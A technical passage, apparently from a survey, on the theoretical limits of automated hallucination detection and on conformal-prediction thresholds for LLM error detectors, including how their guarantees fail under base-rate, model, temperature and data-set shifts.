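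Of every 100 answers, about 30 were wrong before review. Removing 45% of those errors leaves about 17 wrong answers among the 80 that nobody reviewed, or 21%. An unflagged answer is somewhat more likely to be correct than an average one, but a financial analyst who treated unflagged answers as checked would rely on a wrong one about one time in five.

The argument therefore holds only if flags supplement the existing checks. Suppose reviewers check a random half of the answers, which catches about half of the errors of every kind. If they switch to checking only the flagged 20%, they do less than half the work and catch 45% of the errors overall, but they catch only 40% of the confident errors from Qwen3-8B and 26% of those from Llama-3.1-8B. Confident errors are the ones a reader is least likely to question. If readers take the absence of a flag as approval, they may also stop doing their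 own checks that would have caught a false link or a missing condition.

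## What can be proved about detection and about thresholds

Experiments cover only the detectors and data tested, whereas a proof can cover every detector, or every source of data, as long as its assumptions hold. Two bodies of theory apply to run-time detection. One concerns the kinds of examples a detector needs to tell whether a model hallucinates. The other shows how to set a threshold so that errors go undetected no more often than a chosen rate.

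### Detection from true statements alone

Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) describe detection as a game between a detector and an adversary in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*. Both know a collection of possible "worlds", each a set of statements that would all be true together. The collection must be countable, meaning that its members can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, even if the list never ends. The adversary secretly chooses one world, K, as the truth, and also chooses G, the set of everything the model can output. The model hallucinates if G contains any statement outside K.

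The adversary then shows the detector true statements one at a time, in any order and possibly with repeats, but every true statement must eventually appear. At each step, the detector may check finitely many statements to see whether the model can output them, and must then classify the model as hallucinating or not. The detector succeeds if all its classifications are correct from some step onwards. It has unlimited computing power and does not have to identify that step.

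The game is adapted from one that E. Mark Gold proposed in 1967, in which a learner sees the same stream of examples and has to identify K. Karbasi and colleagues prove that a detector can win on a collection if and only if a learner can identify every world in it. Identification is enough for detection because a detector that has identified K can go through all possible statements in order and check whether the model can output any that lie outside K. If there is one, the detector will eventually reach it.

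The other half turns a detector into a learner. The learner discards every candidate world that lacks a statement already shown. It then runs the detector on each remaining candidate as if that candidate were a model's output. A candidate that contains all of K plus some false statements counts as a hallucinating model, so the detector eventually rejects it. The learner picks the first candidate that passes both tests, and in the long run this is K.

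Producing true statements is easier than detecting false ones in this setting. *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) showed that an algorithm can learn to produce only new true statements for every countable collection of infinite worlds, including collections whose worlds no learner could identify.

A small example shows how detection fails. Suppose the statements are the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on. The possible worlds are {1}, {1, 2}, {1, 2, 3} and so on, plus the set of all the numbers. The model can output any number, so it hallucinates in every finite world but not in the infinite one. Asking whether the model can output a given number doesn't help tell these worlds apart, because the answer is always yes.

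| Stage | Numbers shown | The stage ends when the verdict is |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3 (new numbers) | "Does not hallucinate" |
| 2 | 3, 3, 3, 3 (repeats only) | "Hallucinates" |
| 3 | 4, 5 (new numbers) | "Does not hallucinate" |
| 4 | 5, 5, 5 (repeats only) | "Hallucinates" |

Any detector fails in at least one world. If stage 1 never ended, the adversary would go on to show every number, and the detector would be wrong forever in the world where all numbers are true. If stage 2 never ended, the detector would be wrong forever in the world {1, 2, 3}. A detector that avoids both failures has to keep switching, and the adversary can continue the pattern forever. Every number then appears eventually, so the true world is the infinite one, but the detector keeps returning to the wrong verdict, "hallucinates".

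In 1980 Dana Angluin established which collections avoid this problem. Each world must have a "tell-tale", a finite set of its statements that no smaller world inside it contains in full. The infinite world in the example has no tell-tale, because any finite set of its numbers is also contained in the world {1, 2, …, m}, where m is the largest number in the set.

Some infinite collections meet the condition. One consists of the multiples of 1, the multiples of 2, the multiples of 3 and so on. A learner can identify the true set by guessing the multiples of the greatest common divisor of the numbers shown so far. This guess is correct once the smallest number in that set has appeared. Karbasi and colleagues mistakenly present this collection as a case where detection is impossible, but the mistake does not affect the theorem.

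The difficulty remains when examples are drawn at random instead of being ordered by an adversary that adapts to the detector. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, studied learners that receive random examples from a source the adversary chooses. If a collection fails Angluin's condition, no learner's chance of error shrinks to zero for every such source. If it meets the condition, the chance of error can fall almost exponentially with the number of examples. Their result concerns identification, but Karbasi and colleagues say that similar techniques extend it to detection.

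### What one labelled error adds

Karbasi and colleagues prove that detection becomes possible for every countable collection if the adversary must show every possible statement, true or false, with a correct label. The detector outputs "does not hallucinate" until it has seen a statement that is labelled false and that the model can output. After that, it outputs "hallucinates".

In the example, if the truth is {1, 2, 3}, the number 4 eventually arrives with the label "false". Since the model can output 4, this label proves that it hallucinates. If all numbers are true, no such label ever arrives, and the detector is right from the start. A verdict of "hallucinates" is therefore certain, but "does not hallucinate" is always provisional.

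Karbasi and colleagues conclude that expert labels, particularly of errors, are "fundamentally necessary" for automated detection. This conclusion goes further than the proof, because the detector in the game can check only whether the model can output a statement. It cannot use token probabilities or hidden states, and the experiments show that these carry some information about errors. The proof rules out a detector that works in every possible world of a difficult collection, but a detector could still work well in the actual world.

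The theorems also concern whether a model ever hallucinates, whereas run-time detection concerns whether a particular output is false. For a single statement, true examples alone are enough for a detector to eventually reach the right verdict, whichever statements are true. The detector can call the statement false until the statement appears among the examples, and true afterwards. But this rule is useless in practice, because it rejects every true statement that hasn't yet appeared.

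The positive theorem has a similar weakness. Its detector only looks up statements that already have labels, and it succeeds because every false statement eventually gets a label. A real developer labels a few thousand outputs and needs the detector to classify the rest. The theorem therefore provides no evidence that a detector trained on some errors will detect others.

The theorems also don't establish how many examples a detector needs, which Karbasi and colleagues leave as an open problem. *On the Sample Complexity of Language Generation in the Limit* (2026) derives such numbers for generation, with allowances for noisy examples, prompts and feedback. It proves that no algorithm can compute these numbers for the context-free languages, a standard class. Karbasi and colleagues also leave out prompts, although whether an answer such as "Canberra" is correct depends on the question.

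### A threshold that limits misses

A developer with labelled errors can get a more practical guarantee from conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns scores into decisions with a known error rate. In *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021) used it to set alarms for drivers and for robots that grasp objects. In *The Semantic Illusion*, Sinha (2025) applied essentially the same rule to hallucinations.

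Suppose the developer has n labelled hallucinations and a detector that gives higher scores to more suspicious outputs. At most a share α of new hallucinations should escape. The developer sets the threshold in three steps:

1. Sort the n scores from lowest to highest.
2. Calculate k = ⌊α(n + 1)⌋, where the brackets mean rounding down.
3. Flag every new output that scores at or above the k-th lowest score.

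To see why this works, take a new hallucination and place its score in order among the n old ones. If nothing distinguishes the new case from the old ones, it is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places. It escapes only if it scores below the k-th lowest old score, which puts it in one of the first k places. So

P(a new hallucination escapes) ≤ k / (n + 1) ≤ α

The first part is an equality unless scores are tied, and ties can only make escape less likely.

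With n = 99 and α = 0.1, k is 10. If the tenth-lowest score is 0.31, the detector flags every output that scores 0.31 or higher. A new hallucination's score is equally likely to fall in any of 100 positions relative to the 99 existing scores, and ten of those positions are below the threshold, so the detector misses it with a probability of 10%. The proof requires no assumption about the shape of the scores or the quality of the detector. Even random scores would satisfy the bound, but the detector would then also flag about 90% of correct outputs.

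The method needs at least 9 errors for a 10% limit, 19 for 5%, and 99 for 1%. With fewer, k is 0 and the developer has to flag everything. Close to the minimum, false alarms can be very frequent. Luo and colleagues prove that a warning rule based only on the order of the scores must have a false positive rate of at least 1 − (n + 1)α. With nine errors and a 5% limit, such a rule would flag at least half of all correct outputs, however good the detector. Luo and colleagues found that about 30 errors were enough in practice for a 5% limit.

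Because Sinha's formula rounds k up, the true bound can slightly exceed the chosen limit. With 595 hallucinations and a 5% limit, k is 30 and the true bound is 30/596, or 5.03%.

The guarantee covers the share of hallucinations that the detector misses, not the share of unflagged outputs that are wrong. Suppose a detector misses 10% of hallucinations and flags 30% of correct outputs. If 10% of outputs are hallucinations, about 1.6% of the unflagged ones are wrong. If half are hallucinations, 12.5% of the unflagged ones are wrong, although the miss rate is the same.

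### The same method for false alarms

A developer can instead calibrate on correct outputs. With 99 correct outputs and α = 0.1, the detector flags any output scoring above the tenth-highest of their scores. By the same argument, it flags a new correct output with probability at most 10%.

*GridAnchor* (2026), a system that checks claims made by AI agents in energy systems, expresses this rule as a p-value:

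p = (1 + number of calibration outputs that score at least as high) / (n + 1)

Here n is the number of correct calibration outputs. Flagging every claim with p ≤ α keeps the false positive rate at or below α. This bound applies to each claim separately, so longer answers still tend to get more false flags. *GridAnchor* therefore adjusts for the number of claims by comparing the i-th smallest of m p-values with qi/m, for a chosen level q.

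Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, also start from correct outputs but use a different proof. Their test collects the entropy of every token in a set of correct answers. For a new answer, it calculates what share of those values lie at or below the answer's mean entropy, does the same for its highest entropy, and takes the geometric mean of the two shares. If the shares are 0.80 and 0.99, the score is √(0.80 × 0.99) = 0.89. For an answer of m tokens, Villani and colleagues prove that

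false positive rate ≤ exp(−2m(μ − μ₀)² / (ln d)²)

where μ₀ is the mean token entropy of correct answers, μ is a higher mean that fixes the threshold, and d is the size of the vocabulary.

The bound on the false positive rate shrinks as answers get longer, but it can be too weak to use. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and a gap of 0.5 between the two means, the bound is 70% for a 100-token answer and falls to 5% only at about 830 tokens. The experiments limited answers to at most 256 tokens. The actual false positive rate could be much lower.

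The proof also assumes that the entropies within a correct answer are independent draws from one distribution. Villani and colleagues accept that this is only approximately true. Once a model has written the start of a name, for example, the rest is usually predictable.

The miss rate can't be bounded from correct outputs alone, because they don't show how hallucinations score. Villani and colleagues prove that their test catches almost every hallucination in long enough answers, but only if hallucinated tokens have higher mean and maximum entropy than correct ones. If the entropy distributions of hallucinated and correct tokens are identical, as they may be when a model has learned a falsehood, no test of this kind can tell them apart. In 80 combinations of model and data set, the median distance between the two distributions was only 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1.

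Calibrating on hallucinations has the opposite limitation, since it leaves the false positive rate unknown. The uncontrolled error rate depends on how much the scores of correct and hallucinated outputs overlap. Under the earlier assumption of bell-shaped scores, a detector with an AUC of 0.70 that flags 10% of correct outputs misses 71% of hallucinations. If the threshold is instead set so that it misses only 10% of hallucinations, it flags 71% of correct outputs.

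Sinha tested a detector that scored answers mainly by their similarity to the retrieved documents, with thresholds set to catch 95% of hallucinations. On artificial errors, made by swapping answers between questions, the detector caught 95.8% and flagged no correct answers. On HaluEval it caught 94.5% but flagged every correct answer. Sinha calls a guarantee of this sort "technically satisfied but operationally meaningless". A language model acting as judge flagged 7% of the correct answers but caught only 67% of the hallucinations. The detector's problem was its score rather than its threshold, because at a similar recall the similarity scores would still have flagged about 78% of correct answers.

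A developer with labelled hallucinations and labelled correct outputs can satisfy both limits by setting two thresholds. The system accepts outputs below the threshold calibrated on hallucinations and flags those above the threshold calibrated on correct outputs. A person or a slower checker decides on those in between. Under the bell-curve assumption, with both limits at 10%, about 20% of outputs fall in between if the AUC is 0.90, and about 61% if it is 0.70.

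### Where the guarantee needs familiar inputs

The proof of the conformal bound uses one assumption, exchangeability, which means that shuffling the old cases and the new one together would not change their joint probability. It makes the new hallucination equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places. Independent draws from one source are exchangeable, so the bound holds for new inputs of a familiar kind but does not cover new kinds of input.

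Exchangeability can also fail even when the questions stay the same. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) requires the calibration data to be separate from the data used to train the detector. A probe tends to score errors it was trained on higher than new ones, so a threshold calibrated on them would be too high and would miss more new errors. Labelling can cause the same problem. If the annotator overlooks subtle errors, as Obeso and colleagues' annotator probably did, the guarantee covers only errors like those the annotator noticed.

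A gate that changes the text as the model writes adds a difficulty, because later tokens then follow text that the unmodified model might not have written. *COFT* (Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram, 2026) uses conformal thresholds to filter a model's tokens for social bias, and it requires the model to generate the calibration text with the filter running at the same settings that will be used in deployment. A system that corrects hallucinations during generation would need the same precaution.

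A weaker bound survives if the mix of errors changes by a limited amount. Let ρ be the largest factor by which any sort of error has become more common, as a share of all errors. Fayyazi and colleagues prove a bound of this form for their filter, and the same argument works for misses. Whatever share of calibration-type errors the detector misses, no part of that share can grow by more than a factor of ρ, so

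new miss rate ≤ ρ × old miss rate ≤ ρα

Suppose 80% of a legal chatbot's errors during calibration were invented cases and 20% were false links, meaning real cases attached to the wrong rule. The detector catches every invented case and misses half of the false links, for an overall miss rate of 10%. After an update, the model invents fewer cases, and false links make up 60% of its errors. Their share has tripled, so ρ is 3 and the bound is 30%. The detector still misses half of them, so the actual miss rate is also 30%, and the bound can't be improved without further information. If ρ were 10, the bound would be 100% and worthless.

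For a kind of error that never occurred in calibration, ρ is infinite and no bound exists. If the chatbot starts to leave out legal conditions and the calibration set contained no omissions, the detector could miss all of them. If omissions make up 5% of the new errors, they can raise the overall miss rate by up to five percentage points. If they make up most of the errors, the original guarantee is almost useless.

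The developer also has to know ρ. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) estimates how much more common each type of prompt has become and gives the matching calibration examples more weight. According to the paper, the result depends on how good the estimate and the numerical representation of the text are. *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (2026) makes a similar correction using a small classifier with features such as prompt length. Both methods can use unlabelled prompts, which show how the questions have changed but not how the model's errors on the same questions have changed. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) describes a failure caused by a change in the model's errors, in which statistical coverage fell from 90% to 74% because other models in a discussion all gave the same wrong answer.

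### An average, not a promise about one answer

Even when exchangeability holds, the 10% limit is an average over inputs. In the legal example, the detector met the limit during calibration by catching every invented case, but it missed half of the false links. A tenant whose answer contains a false link therefore doesn't have a 90% chance of a warning. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) found similar variation in hallucination detection, where a standard threshold's recall was close to the target on average but varied with the mix of subgroups.

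The limit also applies to the average miss rate across the calibration sets the developer might have drawn. With 99 independently sampled hallucinations and a threshold at the tenth-lowest score, the long-run miss rate would lie between about 5% and 17% for 95% of such sets. With 999 hallucinations and the same 10% limit, the range narrows to about 8% to 12%.

A stricter method, which *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026) attributes to Tong and colleagues, chooses the threshold so that the miss rate stays below the limit with high probability. To be 95% sure of a miss rate below 10%, the developer with 99 hallucinations would have to set the threshold at the fifth-lowest score instead of the tenth-lowest. The lower threshold would also flag more correct outputs.

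Misses can also cluster. Luo and colleagues point out that their guarantee applies to each dangerous situation separately and allows the failures to be correlated. This matters little to a driver who may face one such situation in a lifetime, but more to a company with a large fleet. A chatbot's operator is like the fleet company, since a thousand tenants who ask about the same law may all receive the same unflagged error.

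Calibrating each group of inputs separately makes the guarantee hold within each group. *GridAnchor* does this for six types of claim, which limits false alarms within each type. A legal chatbot could have separate thresholds for tenancy, employment and family law, each based on labelled errors from that area. It couldn't choose a threshold by type of error, because nobody knows at run time whether an answer contains an invented case or a false link. It could instead calculate a threshold for each type of error and apply the lowest to all outputs, which would protect against every type but cause more false alarms.

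Every group needs its own labelled errors, at least nine for a 10% limit. Ten areas of law with 99 errors each would require 990 labelled errors. A guarantee for a single question would make that question its own group. With no labelled errors in that group, k would be 0, and the rule would flag the answer whatever its score.

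## Whether thresholds hold when conditions change

The guarantees for conformal thresholds hold only while new cases resemble the calibration cases. After a system goes into use, errors may become rarer, answers may get longer, or the operator may change the underlying model, often without changing the threshold. Some of the consequences follow from arithmetic alone and occur even if the detector works as well as it did in testing.

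### When errors become rarer or more common

Suppose a detector flags 70% of false names and dates and 10% of correct ones, which is close to what Obeso and colleagues measured on long answers. The table shows this detector's results on 1,000 items at three base rates.

| Base rate | False items flagged | Correct items flagged | Precision | False items among the unflagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 140 of 200 | 80 of 800 | 64% | 7.7% |
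| 5% | 35 of 50 | 95 of 950 | 27% | 1.7% |
| 1% | 7 of 10 | 99 of 990 | 7% | 0.3% |

At a base rate of 1%, 93 of every 100 flags are false alarms. The operator could raise the threshold until 64% of flags were correct again, but if the scores are normally distributed, recall would then drop to about 28% at a base rate of 5% and about 5% at a base rate of 1%.

Conformal limits on misses or on false positives still hold when the base rate changes, but a limit on the error rate among the answers a gate releases does not. If the same detector judged whole answers, 7.7% of the answers released by a gate built on it would be wrong at a base rate of 20%, and 18% would be wrong at a base rate of 40%. An operator who had promised an error rate of at most 10% would exceed it at the higher base rate, even with the same detector.

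Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs*, tested gates that offer this last guarantee. Six open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters extracted names, answered short questions and classified text. Kotte then moved gates between data sets in 16 ways, each time to data where the models' error rate was above the guaranteed limit. The gates exceeded the limit in 14 of these 16 tests.

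In such cases, a gate can keep its promise only by withholding many answers. Let μ be the error rate without a gate, α the limit, and p the share of answers released. Wrong answers make up at most αp of the total among the released answers, and at most 1 − p among the withheld ones, if every withheld answer is wrong. So μ ≤ αp + (1 − p), which gives

share withheld ≥ (μ − α) / (1 − α)

This minimum applies even to a perfect detector. On humanities questions from the MMLU test, where an average of 33% of the models' answers were wrong, a 10% limit means withholding at least 26% of answers. On questions people typed into a search engine, 80% of answers were wrong and the minimum is 78%. On SimpleQA, where 72% of Llama-3.3-70B's answers were wrong, it would be 69%. An operator can calculate the minimum from a modest sample of labelled answers before any calibration. The minimum largely explains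 why, for limits below 20%, the best of three methods certified a gate in only 80 of Kotte's 716 configurations.

### False flags add up within an answer

If an answer has 30 correct names and dates, each with an independent 10% chance of a false flag, the chance of at least one false flag is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or 96%, and the average number is three. Holding that chance to 5% would require a false positive rate per item of 1 − 0.95^(1/30), or about 0.17%. At that rate, a detector with an AUC of 0.90 and bell-shaped scores would catch only about 13% of the false items.

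Flags within an answer are probably not independent. A detector that has learned to flag obscure names may raise ten false flags in an answer about a little-known judge and none in an answer about a famous one. Suppose the detector wrongly flags 40% of the correct items in a fifth of answers, and 2.5% in the rest. The overall rate is still 10%, with an average of three false flags per answer, but only 63% of answers contain at least one. In the extreme case, where the detector flags either every item in an answer or none, the share is 10%.

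An operator who wants a guarantee without measuring how false flags cluster can't count on clustering to allow a higher false-flag rate. The chance of at least one false flag is at most the sum of the 30 separate chances, so a rate of 0.05/30, or 0.167%, keeps it at or below 5% however the flags depend on each other. This is almost the same as the rate required when flags are independent.

The operator can do better by calibrating on whole answers. For each of 99 labelled answers, they record the highest score of any correct item. They then flag only items that score above the fifth-highest of these 99 scores. By the same argument as for single outputs, at most 5% of new answers will contain a false flag, however the false flags cluster. But the new answers must resemble the old ones in length as well as subject, since an answer with 60 names has twice as many chances of a false flag as one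 with 30.

### A well-calibrated score can be nearly useless

An operator could avoid choosing a threshold by showing users the estimated probability that an answer is wrong. This requires good calibration, but a well-calibrated detector may still be unable to tell false answers from true ones. *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) compared six detection methods on 600 answers that four small models (1.5 to 3 billion parameters) gave to 150 questions. It measured calibration error by sorting the answers into ten bins by score and averaging the gap between each bin's mean score and its share of hallucinations, with more weight on fuller bins.

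| Method | Calibration error | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.083 | 0.527 |
| Entailment test | 0.368 | 0.584 |
| Agreement between samples | 0.372 | 0.638 |
| Model's rating of its own answer | 0.390 | 0.688 |
| Language model as judge | 0.392 | 0.510 |
| Search for evidence | 0.510 | 0.454 |

Semantic entropy had by far the lowest calibration error but ranked answers barely better than chance. A detector can be well calibrated without examining the answers. About 56% of the answers were hallucinated, so a program that scored every answer 0.56 would have had a calibration error of almost zero and an AUC of 0.5.

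Even the 0.527 depends on a correction that a live system could not make. Semantic entropy tended to be higher for correct answers than for false ones on these small models, so Cherif reversed the scores after comparing them with the labels. The reversed scores had an AUC of 0.70 on one data set, which contained only five hallucinations, and 0.45 on another, so neither direction gave an AUC above 0.5 on both.

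Calibration also breaks when the base rate changes, even if the detector ranks items as well as before. Suppose the scores are perfectly calibrated on data where 20% of items are false, so that 80% of the items scored 0.8 are false. If the base rate changes to b and nothing else does, the odds that such an item is false become

new odds = old odds × [b / (1 − b)] / [0.2 / 0.8]

If a detector is calibrated on data where 20% of answers are wrong, a score of 0.8 means an 80% chance of error. When the base rate of errors falls to 5%, the same score means a 46% chance, and at 1% it means a 14% chance, provided that scores are distributed as before among correct answers and among wrong ones. An operator who knows the new base rate can correct for the change by multiplying the odds of error for each score by the new base-rate odds divided by the old, but estimating the new rate takes labelled answers.

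In Cherif's data, the share of wrong answers was 2.5% on school science questions, 74% on search-engine questions, and 93% on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Cherif chose the thresholds that gave the best F1 on one data set and applied them to the others. Thresholds from either of the two harder sets had an average F1 of 0.06 on the school questions. On the harder sets they scored 0.82 and 0.85, but flagging every answer would have scored 0.85 and 0.96. The high scores therefore reflect how often these small models were wrong and are not evidence that the thresholds transferred.

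### The same questions with a different model or setting

Conditions can also change while the questions stay the same. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-Based LLMs Robust* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied filters that delete doubtful claims from an answer. A language model splits the answer into claims, another program scores each one, usually against a reference document, and the filter keeps those above a threshold. The developer sets the threshold using labelled answers so that, for example, every remaining claim is true in 90% of answers. Such a filter scores whole claims and usually uses more evidence than a token-level detector, but its threshold relies on the same assumption of exchangeability.

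Chen and colleagues used 50 labelled examples written by GPT-4 to calibrate a filter for a much smaller model, Qwen3-4B. The share of answers with only true claims could then fall below the target, especially when the target was strict, and the shortfall was largest on mathematics. With some of the scorers that compare claims with a document, the filter seemed to stay on target but deleted many true claims, and these scorers behaved differently with other models. The change of model may not be the only cause, because people had labelled the GPT-4 claims, whereas a language model labelled the others.

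In another test, the researchers replaced some of the true claims in each answer with plausible false ones. Factuality dropped sharply as the share of planted claims rose. When 25% of the claims in the test answers were planted, calibrating on answers with 10% planted claims left factuality far below the target. Calibrating on answers with the same share as the test answers restored factuality to the target, but many more answers were then empty.

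By the usual measure, an empty answer counts as factual because it contains no false claim. If a filter deleted everything from the chatbot's reply about withholding rent, the tenant would see a blank page, but the reply would still count as factual. Chen and colleagues therefore also report how many answers keep at least one claim, and found that strict targets left many answers empty. Small calibration sets make this worse. With 50 calibration answers, for example, the rule can meet a target above 98% only by deleting every claim.

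Changing a model's settings can be enough to break a guarantee. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (Doula and Mühlhäuser, 2026) kept the questions and the trained model fixed and changed only the temperature, which controls how strongly a model favours its most likely option, and the numerical precision of the model's weights. The tests covered eight small models and four sets of multiple-choice or classification questions. For each question, a conformal threshold picked a set of options that should contain the right one 90% of the time.

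Changing a model's temperature can make a fixed threshold exclude the right answer. Suppose a model gives three options probabilities of 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15 at a temperature of 1, and the developer sets a threshold at that temperature that keeps every option above 0.20. If the second option is right, the set includes it. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1, which gives about 0.81, 0.14 and 0.05. The options stay in the same order, but the right one is now below the threshold, so the set leaves it out.

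Doula and Mühlhäuser combined four temperatures with three levels of precision to get 12 configurations. The table shows how often the set contained the right option, on average across the eight models, at a temperature of 0.5 and the lowest precision.

| Data set | Calibrated in the same configuration | In another, average | In another, worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 90% | 64% | 51% |
| CommonsenseQA | 91% | 83% | 79% |
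| DBpedia-14 | 90% | 86% | 83% |

On the fourth data set, which tests commands for mobile phones, the average loss was no more than a few percentage points. Temperature was probably the main cause of the losses. Of the 11 mismatched configurations, nine had a different temperature and two differed in precision alone, so these averages don't show how much loss a change in precision causes by itself. The effect varied widely between models. In a test averaged over several running temperatures, the worst calibration on DBpedia-14 gave a statistical coverage of 89% for one model and 22% for another.

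These tests did not include hallucination detectors, but token probabilities and sampled answers also depend on temperature. If an operator lowers the temperature, repeated answers will tend to agree more, semantic entropy will fall, and a fixed threshold will probably miss more errors. Temperature doesn't change the hidden states a model computes for a given text, so it would affect a probe less, although a change in numerical precision would still affect the probe.

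If the operator can list every configuration the system might use, a simple remedy is to calibrate under each one and apply the most cautious threshold. This restored 90% coverage in nearly all cases but made the prediction sets larger. Multiple-choice questions need to be labelled only once, because the correct option is the same under every configuration. With free text, changing the temperature produces new answers that must also be labelled.

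### What a recall guarantee can cost

The most direct way to handle a new source is to label some of its errors and set the threshold again. Sinha did this with the similarity-based detector on WikiBio, RAGTruth and the two data sets already described, each time aiming to catch 95% of hallucinations.

| Data set | Origin of the errors | Hallucinations caught | Correct answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
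| Natural Questions | Answers swapped between questions | 95.8% | 0% |
| WikiBio | GPT-3 | 96.5% | 50% |
| RAGTruth | Six models | 94.5% | 88% |
| HaluEval | ChatGPT | 94.5% | 100% |

Recall was close to the target in every case, but the false alarm rate ranged from 0% to 100%. The false alarm rate for WikiBio is uncertain because 92% of its 238 biographies contained errors, leaving only about 19 correct ones to measure it on.

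The threshold was 0.474 for the swapped answers and 0.060 for HaluEval. If the scores follow bell curves, keeping the 0.474 threshold would have caught only about 16% of HaluEval's hallucinations. Recalibrating raised this to 95%, but only because almost every answer scores above 0.060. The average score was 0.33 for false answers and 0.30 for correct ones, so no threshold could separate them well.

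Changing the score helped more than lowering the target. Two entailment models combined flagged 57% of HaluEval's correct answers and caught 93% of its hallucinations.

Sinha concludes that detecting realistic errors requires reasoning about facts, because the language model used as a judge raised far fewer false alarms. The HaluEval data set is weak evidence for this, since Hussain and Kantarcioglu describe differences in wording between its true and false answers that may have helped the judge.

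### Repairs that need fewer labels

Labelling the errors from every new source takes time, so several methods try to correct a threshold with less information. Each one replaces the missing labels with an assumption about what has stayed the same.

| Repair | What the operator needs from the new source | What has to stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Weight old examples by similarity to the new questions | A batch of unlabelled questions | How scores behave on similar questions |
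| Set a separate threshold for each question | Only the question itself | The kinds of question, though not their mix |
| Adjust the threshold after each answer | A verdict on every released answer | Nothing exactly, but changes have to be gradual |
| Certify a gate or refuse | Many unlabelled questions | The chance of an error on any given question |

*Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* gives more weight to old questions that resemble the new ones. A program turns each question into a list of 384 numbers that represents its meaning, and a classifier learns to tell old questions from new ones. If the classifier assigns an old question a probability c of being new, and there are equally many old and new questions, the question's weight is c / (1 − c). A probability of 0.75 gives a weight of 3, and a probability of 0.1 gives about 0.11. The threshold is then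 a weighted percentile of the old questions' scores, with some extra weight on the cautious side.

Unequal weights reduce the effective number of examples, which is (Σw)² / Σw², where w is the weight of each example. If 10 of 100 examples have a weight of 9 and the rest have a weight of 0.1, the effective number is about 12.

The researchers tested the method on multiple-choice exam questions, calibrating on one subject and testing on another, for all 272 ordered pairs of 17 subjects and for 16 models. The set of options was meant to include the right answer 90% of the time. For several models, the standard method missed this target in more than half of the pairs. Weighting raised the median rate for every model and helped most where the shortfall was largest, while the sets grew only modestly, but some pairs still missed the target. The method's proof allows for a shortfall that depends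 on how differently the scores behave in the two subjects, and measuring that difference requires labels from the new subject.

If new inputs are only a different mixture of familiar kinds, the operator doesn't need a batch of them. For each new question, *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* finds the labelled hallucinations whose questions are most similar, gives the closest ones the most weight, and computes a threshold from them. Across 100 mixtures of Llama-3-8B's answers to quiz questions and school mathematics, recall varied much less than it did with a standard threshold.

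This was an easy case, because quiz questions look nothing like mathematical problems. The researchers have proofs for a related method that trains a classifier on known subgroups, but they have only experimental evidence for the hallucination version. A request to summarise a contract would belong to neither group, but the method would still compute a threshold from the nearest quiz or mathematics questions.

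*Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) also adapts the threshold to the question, in a filter that deletes doubtful claims. The method uses one set of labelled answers to predict how strict the threshold should be for a given question, and a second set to correct the predictions. This can account for differences in difficulty between questions. But the correction assumes that new questions come from the same source as the second set, so the method still needs familiar inputs.

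An operator can also keep adjusting the threshold while the system runs. Kotte tested a rule that moves it by a small step after each question, in proportion to the difference between the error limit and the latest error. When conditions changed gradually, the rule cut violations of the limit from 60% to 4%. On the abrupt moves between data sets, it did no better than a fixed threshold, failing in 14 of 16 cases at all seven step sizes.

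The failures are hard to interpret, because the printed rule seems to move the threshold in the wrong direction. It lowers the threshold after an error, but the gate releases answers that score above the threshold, so each error would make it release more. Kotte's program may differ from the printed rule. The rule also counts every withheld answer as free of error, so a gate that released 20% of its answers would meet a 10% limit even if half of the released answers were wrong. And the rule requires somebody to check each released answer, which would remove much of the reason for having a detector.

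### Refusing to certify

The remaining option is to give no guarantee when the data don't support one. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Certify or Refuse*, designed a test that either certifies a gate or withholds the certificate. A certificate means that at most a share α of the released answers are wrong, and that the gate releases answers to at least a share β of the questions. Without the second condition, a gate could meet almost any error limit by releasing almost nothing. The test estimates the error rate from labelled answers in the old source, weighted by how common each group of questions is in the new source. It estimates the answer rate from unlabelled questions in the new source.

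The researchers calibrated gates on questions about Wikipedia passages (SQuAD) and moved them to questions about news articles (NewsQA). They required an error rate of at most 10% and an answer rate of at least 60%. The test approved no gate in any of the 2,000 runs, 1,000 for each of two models. They compared this with a naive method that takes the estimates at face value. With Llama-3-8B, the naive method approved a gate in 99.9% of runs, and the actual error rate was 27.8%. With a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it approved a gate only once, and the error rate was 21.9%.

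Refusing seems to have been correct, since the labels for the news questions later suggested that Llama-3-8B could have answered only about 5% of them within the 10% limit, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash about 21%. But a test that always refused would have done equally well, so this experiment doesn't show that the method can recognise a gate that works.

Simulations provide some evidence that the test can certify a gate, but it rarely did. It certified one in 8 of 1,024 simulated settings, whereas a version given the exact new frequency of each group certified one in 583. Neither version issued a false certificate. In one setting where both eventually succeeded every time, the test needed about a million examples, while the version given the frequencies needed about 16,000. The number of labelled answers needed also grows as the required answer rate approaches the highest possible rate, roughly quadrupling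 each time the gap between them halves.

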